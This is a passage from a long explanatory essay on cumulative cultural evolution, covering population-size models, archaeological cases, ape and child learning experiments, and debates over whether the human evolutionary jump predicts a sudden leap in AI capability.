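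However, Tasmanians may never have had some of the tools they lacked. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up. To make a bone point, they broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. This is easier than weaving a basket or building a waterproof shelter, both of which Tasmanians still did when Europeans arrived. If their population had been too small to maintain hard skills, they should have stopped making baskets before they stopped making bone points.

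Henrich suggested that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so losing a simple point might have been part of losing a harder craft. That is possible, but nobody has found the clothing. The evidence for a loss of fishing is also disputed. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later described Tasmanians as disgusted by fish. One archaeologist has proposed that the older bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in later layers that have no fish bones.

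Tasmania is therefore good evidence that a long-isolated people can have few tools, but weak evidence that the Tasmanians lost the difficult ones first. People on other islands also lost technology. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders, in what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century the islanders had only flimsy bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing, although they had the materials for something better. Like the Polar Inuit's loss of kayaks, this loss is hard to explain as a sensible choice by people who no longer needed boats.

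### Whether learners copy the best person

Henrich's model assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person alive, which nobody thinks is literally true. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) raises the possibility that his result depends on this assumption and on the Gumbel distribution. The distribution matters little, because an ordinary bell curve gives a similar but somewhat smaller effect. The choice of teacher matters more. In simulations that Vaesen and colleagues report, population size made no difference to skill when children learned only from their parents or when everyone copied the most common behaviour. When people copied at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. They add that, according to several field studies, people in small societies learn mostly from their parents.

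In their 2016 reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue that people learn in two stages, first from their families as children and later from others who are clearly more skilled. Aka foragers in central Africa mostly named a parent when researchers asked who had taught them. But Aka boys and young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. The Aka have also recently taken up the crossbow, which the first users can't have learned from their parents.

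Henrich's 2004 model already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is p times as large, but the population size needed to maintain the skill stays the same. This generously assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. Without that assumption, the threshold would rise only moderately. If half the learners copied the best person, a group about twice as large would have enough of them to maintain the skill. Population size stops mattering in this model only if nobody seeks out a better teacher, and the evidence from foragers is against that.

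Another objection is that a drop in skill need not make people abandon a tool. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some of its members, and then catches only 90. Instead of switching to hook and line, the survivors could practise more or accept the smaller catch, especially as they have fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues reply that some knowledge is all or nothing, since a bow without a string is useless, not just 10 per cent worse. Both points seem right, for different tools. The model describes how well people do something, but it doesn't by itself explain why they stop doing it.

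Laboratory experiments avoid the uncertainty about who learned from whom. In studies that Henrich and colleagues review, larger groups usually did better at tasks such as tying knots, solving jigsaw puzzles and building virtual totem poles. In one of these studies, published in 2013, Maxime Derex and others showed groups how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool permanently.

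*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. Planes flew further from one generation to the next when each participant saw the work of one predecessor, but not when participants saw the work of two or four, even though they then had better designs to copy. Seeing more designs may have overloaded their memory. But people who worked alone improved by about as much as those who saw one predecessor's work, so participants may have learned mainly by trial and error.

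The anthropologist Adrian Bell tested the model on women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their skill followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that the skill could easily decline if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after Europeans arrived, and weavers had to work it out again from a tattered museum specimen. This shows that the losses Henrich describes are realistic, but it doesn't show that they explain the archaeological record.

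### Counting people and counting tools

If the model is right, larger populations should have larger or more complex toolkits. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten fishing and farming peoples in the Pacific, where the sea makes the boundaries between populations clearer. The larger populations had more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had both more tools and more complex ones.

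Tests on foragers have mostly failed to show that population size affects the complexity of their tools. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause. Only two supported an effect of population, and both concerned people who produced their own food rather than foraging. In four others, tool complexity correlated with environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food, and not with population size. Planer and Pain report several surveys in which risk predicted foragers' toolkits better than population density did.

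Specialization could also explain the positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who improve because they practise one craft all day. Neither of the two supportive studies allowed for this.

Henrich and colleagues object that the studies of foragers defined populations too narrowly. One study treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups married, raided and held ceremonies together. It also separated the Hupa, Karok and Yurok of California, who used the same shell money. Comparing such groups is like asking whether larger American cities use more kinds of tools than smaller ones. Some of the population figures were doubtful. One source gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, and another gives 3,900.

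These are good reasons to discount the negative results, but they also make the theory harder to test, because its defenders can blame almost any failure on a poor measure of contact. A fair test would require researchers to measure contact independently, for example by tracing shells or stone from known sources, before counting the tools.

Languages are a promising way to test whether population size affects innovation, because speakers of different languages find it hard to share words. One study of Polynesian languages found that larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. Words differ from tools in many ways, but colder winters don't make people need more words, as they can with tools.

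Differences in food may also hide an effect of population size on foragers' tools. Timbrell, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Climate seasonality and predictability during the middle stone age*, explain that people can gather plants with very simple tools, but need tools with more parts to catch fish and game. Places with few edible plants also support fewer people. Foragers there may be few and still have complex tools, even if contact with more people would have improved those tools further.

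Timbrell and colleagues therefore treat risk and population as causes that work together. They also argue that specialised tools are worth making only where people can predict what food they will find. Across 58 Middle Stone Age sites, they found that people in north-west Africa lived in cooler, drier places with larger seasonal temperature swings than people in eastern Africa did. These differences alone could have led two equally large and well-connected populations to make different tools.

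### Population and the African bursts

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a version of Henrich's model to study why art, ornaments and complex tools appeared at different times in different regions. In their simulations, children learned from a parent and could then learn from someone more skilled, and people moved between groups. Skill rose when groups were closer together or more people moved between them.

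Powell and his colleagues then estimated past populations from the mitochondrial DNA of living people. They took the density of Europe at the start of the Upper Paleolithic as a benchmark and asked when other regions had reached it. If density was the cause, similar behaviour should have appeared in each region at about that time. The dates matched fairly well in some regions but not in southern, central and northern Asia, where the researchers thought the genetic estimates were unreliable.

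Vaesen and colleagues argue that a later estimate, based on many parts of the genome, reverses the result. In that estimate, African populations shrank between 90 and 75 ka, when people there were taking up new techniques, and European populations were at their smallest when the Upper Paleolithic began.

Both estimates of past population size are based on the diversity of living people's DNA. But a population that splits into separate groups also keeps more diversity, so isolation can look like growth, and contact can look like decline. Henrich and colleagues point out that contact should help people share techniques, so an apparent fall in population could coincide with faster innovation. This answers Vaesen and colleagues, but it also weakens the original evidence, because Powell and colleagues relied on the same kind of inference. Powell's group tried to avoid the problem by trusting only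 regions where people had clearly mixed. Current genetic evidence can't show whether population growth caused the African bursts.

### Why some separation helps

In Henrich's model, more contact is always better because the skill can only go up or down. Real techniques can also develop in different directions, so if everyone in a large group immediately copies the first good solution, nobody may discover a different one that would have been more useful later.

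Suppose an invention requires two techniques, A and B, and a group that finds one of them stops looking for the other. A single well-connected group will never have both. Two separate groups have a 50 per cent chance of finding both between them, and four groups have an 87.5 per cent chance. Once travellers bring A and B together, someone can combine them. But if the groups are too small or meet too rarely, they may forget a technique before anyone else learns it.

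Contact between groups also makes many new combinations possible. If two groups each have 20 techniques that the other lacks, each group can try 190 pairs, for a total of 380. Once they meet, 780 pairs are possible. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models populations that innovate separately and then exchange migrants. In this model, small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects on the number of techniques, whereas in Henrich's model each added person has a smaller effect than the last. In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, partly connected groups showed more cultural accumulation than fully connected ones.

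Living foragers have roughly this kind of society. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that families belong to small camps but move between them every 16 days on average. The interval ranges from six days among the Ache of South America to 63 among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. Because both men and women leave the camps they were born in, people often live among non-relatives. A male chimpanzee may watch about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a forager may watch more than 300 men.

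Foragers also have customs that keep distant groups in touch. Some people in the Kalahari have up to 15 exchange partners, who may live as far as 100 miles away, and get about 70 per cent of their possessions through exchange. Hadza men gamble for arrowheads, scrap metal and poison, which spreads these goods over hundreds of miles.

Separation within a group lets its members collectively know more than any one person could remember. Members of one BaYaka population in the Congo together knew 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all. When researchers simulated how inventions spread through the real social networks of BaYaka and Agta foragers, major new combinations appeared sooner because the networks were made up of close-knit camps linked by visitors.

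The age of this pattern is less clear. We can't assume that people in the Middle Stone Age lived like today's foragers, many of whom trade with farmers. But there is early evidence of long-distance contact. By about 200 ka, people in Africa had carried obsidian, a volcanic glass, more than 160 km. Isotopes in ostrich eggshell beads from about 33 ka suggest exchange networks much like those of the Kalahari today.

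### The pan-African model

In *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct when African populations were in contact. They used 1,242 dated archaeological assemblages and simulations of past climate to work out which conditions people could live in, and where those conditions existed at different times over the last 200,000 years. They then simulated populations growing, shrinking and moving across the continent, and kept the 1,000 simulations that best matched the genetic differences between African forager populations.

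They tried four starting points: one each in eastern, northern and southern Africa, and a population already spread across the continent. The last fitted best, with a probability of 52 per cent, but from 200,000 years ago all four gave nearly the same history, in which populations repeatedly lost and regained contact.

The team tested this history against 45 skulls from 14 populations, which it had not used to build the model. The simulations' predictions of how much the skulls differ correlated moderately with the real differences (about 0.46 for the best-fitting start), and distance between the sites did not explain the match. This is impressive, given that no ancient African genome is older than 15 ka. But the skulls are evidence only of who mixed with whom, and the model makes no numerical predictions about tools.

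In the simulations, southern Africa, eastern Africa and the Maghreb (north-west Africa) stayed populated almost throughout, and most of the early innovations come from these regions. The population of southern Africa began to grow about 95 ka and peaked about 80 ka, around the time people engraved ochre at Blombos. Contact then spread across the continent between 70 and 65 ka, for the first time since 200 ka. People at Panga ya Saidi switched to small tools around then. West Africa was isolated for long periods, which could explain why Middle Stone Age toolmaking lasted so long there.

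Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues stress that such matches do not show causation, and they list exceptions. Some of the matches are also loose. The researchers link the Still Bay tradition to the period of wide contact, but by the usual dates the tradition began about 75 ka and was ending when that period started. Because there are many innovations and several periods of growth or contact, some would coincide by chance.

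The direction of cause is also uncertain. In the model, part of the increase in contact after 70 ka comes from people living in more seasonal environments than before, and the team suggests that new techniques may have made this possible. If so, innovation helped increase contact as well as resulting from it. The African finds fit a history of separation and contact better than they fit steady growth or a single revolution, though the evidence so far allows only a rough fit.

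### The last 12,000 years

The link between numbers and innovation is easiest to see after people began to farm. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer started from the idea that every person has some small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can then use the invention. Twice as many people should therefore produce ideas twice as fast. For most of history, better technology mainly meant more food, and more food meant more people. If each idea lets the population grow by a certain percentage, then

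dN/dt = cN²

where N is the population, t is time and c is a constant. In ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, but here each takes half as long as the one before.

Actual population growth sped up in roughly this way. The world's population took thousands of years to reach one billion, at the beginning of the nineteenth century. It reached two billion about 120 years later and four billion only 47 years after that. The next doubling, to eight billion, took 48 years. Growth stopped accelerating because people in richer societies have fewer children and better technology no longer leads to faster population growth.

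Henrich's formula would not produce such an acceleration. For a skill with α/β of 8, an increase from five million learners to five billion would less than double the rate of improvement, because only the best person matters. In Kremer's account every inventor matters, including those working on different problems. His account better suits farming and industrial societies, whose members together know many more kinds of things and no longer each try to learn them all. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) adds the cost of learning to Henrich's model. This cost limits how much one person can learn, and specialization is a way around that limit.

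*Stochasticity in cultural evolution* points out that most models of cultural change still treat population size as fixed. But farming and medicine change population size, which makes it hard to tell whether population growth caused faster innovation or resulted from it. If technology had sped up for some other reason, such as writing, trade or a stable climate, population would still have grown faster. Larger modern cities produce more patents, but inventors also move to large cities.

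Brains changed far less than technology over this period. They had stopped growing by about 10,000 years ago, and recent selection on genes linked to schooling was at most slight and uneven between regions. Technology can therefore accumulate far faster without a comparable change in the brain. Population size and contact probably contributed to the acceleration, along with writing, institutions and specialisation, but nobody has measured their separate effects.

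None of this explains how people became able to accumulate culture. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and α and β depend partly on those abilities. If chimpanzees copied a skill so badly that α/β was 20, they would need about 270 million learners to maintain it, so a larger population could not practically make up for their poor learning.

The same formula shows why the African record is hard to interpret. A small improvement in learning that lowers α/β from 9 to 8 has the same effect on a skill as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. An archaeologist who found more complex tools after such a change could not tell from the tools whether people had become better learners or had met more people to learn from. We have independent reasons to think that people's inherited abilities stayed much the same over the last 12,000 years, but we have no such reasons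 for the period when *Homo sapiens* was evolving.

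## What separates human children from other apes

Psychologists can't test how well extinct hominins learned, but they can give children and living apes the same problems. If humans are special mainly because they learn from one another, young children should already do this better than apes, even when they are no better at solving problems alone.

### The same tests for three species

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis. The rival hypothesis is that humans have greater general intelligence than other apes. If so, larger brains would help with every kind of thinking, including memory and planning, and children should outdo apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones.

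The team tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Borneo and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each worked through 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying and failing to do, and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

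| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading aims and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did about twice as well on the social ones. But the social average exaggerates the contrast, because a third of it comes from learning from a demonstration, which was tested in only three trials. Without those trials, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20.

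The children's tie with the chimpanzees on causes and tools also depends on one task. In its single trial, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees used a stick to pull in a reward, but only 23 per cent of the children did. On the other three tasks, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the food, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may therefore be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts that cause other people's behaviour. This would fit Osiurak and Reynaud's view that only humans reason about forces they cannot see.

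Guessing could also have hidden differences between species on the physical tasks, since participants could succeed by luck on 90 per cent of them, against 33 per cent of the social tasks. Suppose one species knows which of two cups holds the food 60 per cent of the time, another knows 20 per cent of the time, and both guess the rest of the time. They will score 80 and 60 per cent, so a real gap of 40 points will look like 20.

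### Age, testers and upbringing

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would have done far better than a toddler on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers because they had not yet learned to read or count at school, and they attribute most of what children gain later to culture. But children's brains also keep maturing for many years, regardless of schooling. A tie between a toddler and a ten-year-old chimpanzee therefore doesn't show that the two species inherit the same capacity for physical reasoning. Culture had also already influenced the toddlers, since they had been talking for about a year.

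All the testers were human, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. The team replied that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that the partner's species mattered. Shyness probably doesn't explain the apes' low scores, because the children were shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. The apes may still have found human gestures less meaningful than the children did. Dogs, which people have bred to live with them, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks of this kind and worse on physical ones, so skill at reading human signals is not enough to produce a human kind of culture.

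The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, but not in human families. Henrich and Tennie report in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans* that apes with an intensive human upbringing are generally better at learning from others than apes that live mainly with their own kind, and that apes raised in isolation do worst. Upbringing therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because chimpanzees that people raised like human children did not learn human culture either.

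Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The results cast doubt on the physical half of the comparison. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes had. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. If the tests barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, they may also be too coarse to detect a difference between chimpanzees and children. But that would be no reason to doubt the very large difference they did show between children and apes in learning from a demonstration.

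Apes may have some idea of what others are thinking, despite their low scores on the social tasks. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object was, as if expecting the person to search there.

### The puzzle box

The ratchet effect involves much more than a single demonstration. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tried to reproduce it with a three-stage box. Pushing a door aside released a piece of carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a piece of apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still and released a grape. Children instead got stickers, which were larger and more attractive at each stage.

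Researchers gave a three-stage puzzle box to 35 children aged three and four, in eight nursery groups, for two and a half hours, and 15 of the children reached the last stage. Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in total, had the box for 30 hours each. One chimpanzee reached the last stage and another four reached the second. In a group of capuchin monkeys, two reached the second stage in 53 hours and none reached the third. The researchers also trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to open all three stages, but her companions did little better than chimpanzees in the groups without a trained member.

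The team used the results to test eight explanations for the rarity of cumulative culture. Each explanation had to fit the differences both between species and between individuals of the same species. Four explanations failed. Animals that lost more food to thieves did not perform worse, high-ranking animals did not consistently monopolise the box, and other animals did not ignore low-ranking ones. The chimpanzees had not settled for carrots either, since they poked stalks through the smelling holes in the doors 29 times, each time trying to reach the best food available.

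The results supported the other four explanations, which were teaching, language, imitation and generosity. The researchers saw 23 clear cases of teaching, all among the children and all involving speech, such as "push that button there". Children gave one another stickers 215 times, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away any food. Only the children copied the last user's action more often than they did something different. Of the 15 children who reached the last stage, nine had received instruction, 11 had mostly copied and 11 had received stickers. All 15 had at least one of these kinds of support, whereas seven of the eight children who never opened the first stage had none.

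Dean and colleagues argue that children succeeded because others taught them and gave them stickers. A clever child might both copy well and solve the box, they say, but cleverness would not explain why other children taught that child or gave it stickers. The child's group could explain this, however, because once one member had solved the box, the group had more stickers to give away, more to teach and more successes to watch. Children who received stickers would then be more likely to succeed even if the stickers didn't help them, and it is hard to see how a sticker would help a child learn to turn a dial. An experimenter could separate these causes by preventing some groups from talking and others from sharing.

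The box also may not have tested cumulative culture. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) argues that it did if the term means learning in successive steps, but not if it means passing Boyd and Richerson's harder test, that no individual could have invented the result. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner objected that the results do not show that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture entirely. Chimpanzees can imitate and be generous, she said, but they take longer to invent things and need more demonstrations.

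### Whether apes copy know-how

Different chimpanzee communities use different tools, and many researchers have inferred that young chimpanzees copy techniques from their elders. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that apes work out the know-how for most or all of their techniques themselves. On this view, an ape that watches another crack nuts learns that nuts are worth attention and that stones are involved, but works out for itself how to place the nut and strike it. Techniques that an ape can work out this way are in its "zone of latent solutions", and some archaeologists place early stone tools in the same category.

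They explain the idea with the game in which people whisper a sentence along a line. The sentence soon changes because each player copies the previous player's mistakes. In another version, each player only taps the next on the shoulder, and a helper standing behind that player whispers the original sentence. Everyone ends up with nearly the same sentence, although no player has copied another. Similarly, the fact that all the chimpanzees in a community crack nuts the same way isn't enough to show that they copied the technique from each other.

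If this is right, ape techniques cannot improve much over generations, because each ape goes back to what it could have invented anyway. Tennie and colleagues point out that chimpanzees were cracking nuts 4,300 years ago with the same kinds of materials as today. If they had been copying one another all that time, copying errors should have changed the technique. But Tennie and colleagues accept that a technique can also stay the same because there is only one good way to do the job. Archaeologists face the same difficulty with handaxes.

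Captive primates that had probably never seen nut-cracking have invented it. This is better evidence than results from the wild, which are harder to interpret. In *Appropriate knowledge of wild chimpanzee behavior*, Koops, Biro and colleagues (2023) defend a field experiment in which researchers gave nuts and stones to wild chimpanzees that did not crack nuts. About 20 of the animals made roughly 100 visits over more than a year, and none cracked a nut. Critics replied that these chimpanzees may not have wanted to eat the nuts. The experiment also had no trained chimpanzee to demonstrate nut-cracking, so it could not test whether the others would have learned by watching.

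### Learning what nobody had discovered

Two experiments published in March 2024 included such a model. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups in Zambia, totaling 66 chimpanzees. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a stiff drawer, hold it open, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer close. The chimpanzees tried hard, and each group once broke the lid off and ate the stored peanuts. But in three months none of them worked the machine properly.

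The team then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 of the other 64 learned to use the machine. All 14 had seen it done at least nine times, and chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. A statistical model comparing the order in which they learned with what each had seen suggested that social learning accounted for at least 18.5 per cent of the cases and possibly all.

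This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others something they find very hard to discover, but weaker evidence that no chimpanzee could discover it alone. If each chimpanzee independently had a one in 50 chance of discovering the skill, all 66 would still fail about 26 per cent of the time. It is also uncertain whether the learners copied know-how. They might have learned by watching only that the balls and the drawer belonged together, and then worked out the movements themselves. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave that question to later experiments.

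The chimpanzees also differed widely from one another. One called Rachel learned after nearby companions had worked the machine nine times, and went on to use it 926 times. Another, Renate, was close by for 406 successes and never learned. Whether culture accumulates depends on how many individuals learn a skill, as well as on whether any can. Suppose a technique consists of three skills, each building on the last, and 22 per cent of chimpanzees learn each new skill, as they did here. Of 64 chimpanzees, 14 would learn the first, three the second and, on average, fewer than one the third. At 86 per cent, the children's score for learning from a demonstration, about 41 would learn all three.

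Henrich and Tennie argue that researchers should measure how often and how accurately a species copies, because a little imitation often has the same effect as none. They describe an experiment in which chimpanzees kept using a method they had found themselves even when most of their group used another. The chimpanzees switched only when the other method gave them five times as much food. If wild chimpanzees are equally reluctant to change, small improvements will rarely spread.

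In the other experiment, reported in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a box of sugar solution that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside and then a red one. Pushing the blue tab alone earned no reward. Three colonies had the box for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened it. Even the bees trained as models would not push the blue tab until the researchers added a reward for doing so, which they later removed. Yet five of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box by foraging alongside a trained one.

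All five bees that learned had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately did not learn. If the technique made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The learners often followed close behind their partners, so they may have been led through the movement without having to imitate it.

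Bumblebees can learn from others what they could not discover alone, an ability many researchers had thought only humans had. They can do this without anything like human teaching or imitation. The ability depends on how poor a species is at discovery as well as on how good it is at learning from others. Bumblebees may have it partly because they seem unable to discover the value of an unrewarded first step.

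### Open-ended culture

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that researchers have been looking for the wrong difference, because neither accurate transmission nor accumulation is unique to humans. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, starts her nest with a mouthful of fungus from her mother's, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that some bighorn sheep that people moved to new ranges did not migrate at first, but over several generations they travelled further and became better at reaching fresh grass on time.

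*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* calls the evidence for cumulative culture in animals limited, circumstantial and contested. Whether animals have it depends largely on the definition, since they meet Mesoudi and Thornton's four conditions more easily than Boyd and Richerson's test.

Morgan and Feldman also compared human culture with other ways parents affect their offspring without changing their genes, such as passing on chemical marks that alter how active a gene is. These effects can also accumulate, but they eventually reach a limit, whereas human culture, on their account, can keep accumulating. They suggest that people can hold long sequences of actions in mind and nest one goal inside another. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives the example of making breakfast for his sons, in which fetching the pots, measuring,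 cooking and serving are separate goals, each with its own steps.

Length could matter a great deal because each added step multiplies the number of possible sequences. With ten possible actions, there are 1,110 sequences of up to three steps, so a population limited to three steps would eventually run out of new ones. There are a billion billion sequences of 18 steps, the length of the longest stone toolmaking sequences in Paige and Perreault's study. Most would be useless, but nobody could ever try them all.

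An invention can also create new uses for older ones. In The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the anthropologist Eli Elster imagines chimpanzees that gradually learn to choose better stones for cracking nuts. They would reach a limit unless one of them tied a stone to a stick. Once people have invented the handle, they can add one to a blade or a brush. Elster also uses "open-ended" to describe the range of human culture, which includes clothes, songs and table manners, while animal traditions mostly concern food and mating.

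Morgan and Feldman's proposal explains why animal traditions could accumulate for a while and then stop. But nobody has worked out how to measure open-endedness, or whether human culture has limits that people have not yet reached. Some of the ability may also come from culture. A cook who has learned to make a sauce can treat it as one step in a larger recipe, and a written recipe allows more steps than anyone could remember. The difference between minds that they propose might therefore have started small and grown as people inherited more ready-made procedures.

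### Social learning and the brain

If Morgan and Feldman are right, the important change was in how people plan, which is close to Pinker's view that individual thinking came first. If Dean and colleagues are right, the change was in how people teach, copy and share. Both are changes in what minds can do, so evidence that children succeed by learning from others supports the importance of culture and can also be evidence that human brains changed in a way that chimpanzee brains did not. It would not be evidence of a change in the brain if children acquired the skill they use to learn entirely from other people, as Heyes argues they do with imitation.

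Social and individual learning may also have improved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. Both lived in similar zoo conditions, and the Sumatrans solved problems better. The team proposes that species with more chances to learn from others evolved better brains for learning of every kind. But the study compared only two species, so some other difference between them could be responsible. Henrich and Tennie raise the opposite possibility for chimpanzees, that their limited social learning is a by-product of selection for working things out alone.

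*Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review of theories of human evolution, treats cumulative culture as something that amplified changes in human thinking but did not set their direction. This view leaves open what started those changes and when. Experiments on living species cannot date them, because the difference between a child and a chimpanzee could have arisen at any time in the last six million years. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the crucial social skills evolved after *Homo erectus* of one to two million years ago, because its brain growth in childhood was more like a chimpanzee's and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. That evidence comes from fossils and tools and is no more secure than the rest of that record.

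## The argument that the human jump will not repeat itself in AI

Some AI researchers think a modest change in the brain caused the human jump, and infer that a modest change to an AI system could also make it enormously more capable. Others think humans made their jump for reasons that do not apply to AI.

### From apes to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021), who both work on AI safety, debated this inference in writing. They disagree about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky thinks AI could transform the world without any such warning, and cites human evolution as evidence.

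Yudkowsky argues that natural selection made fairly few genetic changes after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, and favoured them because they helped with tasks such as chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other people. But people later used the same brains for chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of their ancestors had needed. He concludes that some small changes to a mind's design produce large gains in capability.

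If AI developers reach a point where a small improvement produces a large jump in capability, they may see little sign of the jump in the system they had just before it. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech", but no chimpanzee has built a spaceship that gets 10 per cent of the way to the Moon.

However, the genetic changes may not have been few, since most of the human traits that geneticists have studied depend on thousands of variants.

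The inference also depends on how much of the gain came from changes in the brain. The people who built the first nuclear reactor had learned from books and teachers. Yudkowsky allows for this and says that later mental inventions, such as writing and science, needed no new kind of brain. But if those inventions produced most of the gain, the change in the brain only made the gain possible.

### Pope's reply

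The AI researcher Quintin Pope developed this point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an essay contest run by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. His argument goes as follows:

1. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it has learned disappears when it dies.
2. Natural selection carries information from one generation to the next only by slightly changing how common different genes are.
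3. Learning within a lifetime is much faster than natural selection.
4. Human culture lets each generation pass on part of what it has learned.
5. Once people could do this, their progress sped up enormously, even though their brains had not suddenly improved.
6. AI developers do not throw away learning on this scale, so they have no comparable waste to recover.
7. Human evolution is therefore no evidence that AI will make a sudden jump.

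Pope supports the third and fourth steps with a rough estimate. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second to what it has learned, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One person then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning becomes a lasting part of culture, culture advances about 120,000 times as fast as genes, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

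This calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because the brain is a better learner, but he doesn't measure the effect of either. An update could easily be worth far less. It might slightly improve how someone catches a ball, whereas a generation of selection tests the genes of a whole population over entire lifetimes. If a generation of selection is worth 1,000 updates, culture's advantage falls to about 120 times. If it is worth 100,000, the advantage almost disappears.

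The one part in 10,000 is also a guess. Much of human learning goes into things every child has to learn again, such as walking and recognising the neighbours. But Pope counts only one brain, and a thousand people can make many different discoveries in the same 20 years. Culture can change faster than genes, since the Greenland hunters developed a kayak keel in about 50 years, but nobody knows how many times faster.

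The archaeological record also fits poorly with a sudden release of wasted learning. If culture advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes, 20 years of it would match two million years of natural selection. Yet toolmakers seem to have depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, and nobody farmed until about 12,000 years ago. Pope's argument may explain why culture could overtake genetic evolution, but not why culture took so long to change how people lived.

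### Whether AI training wastes anything

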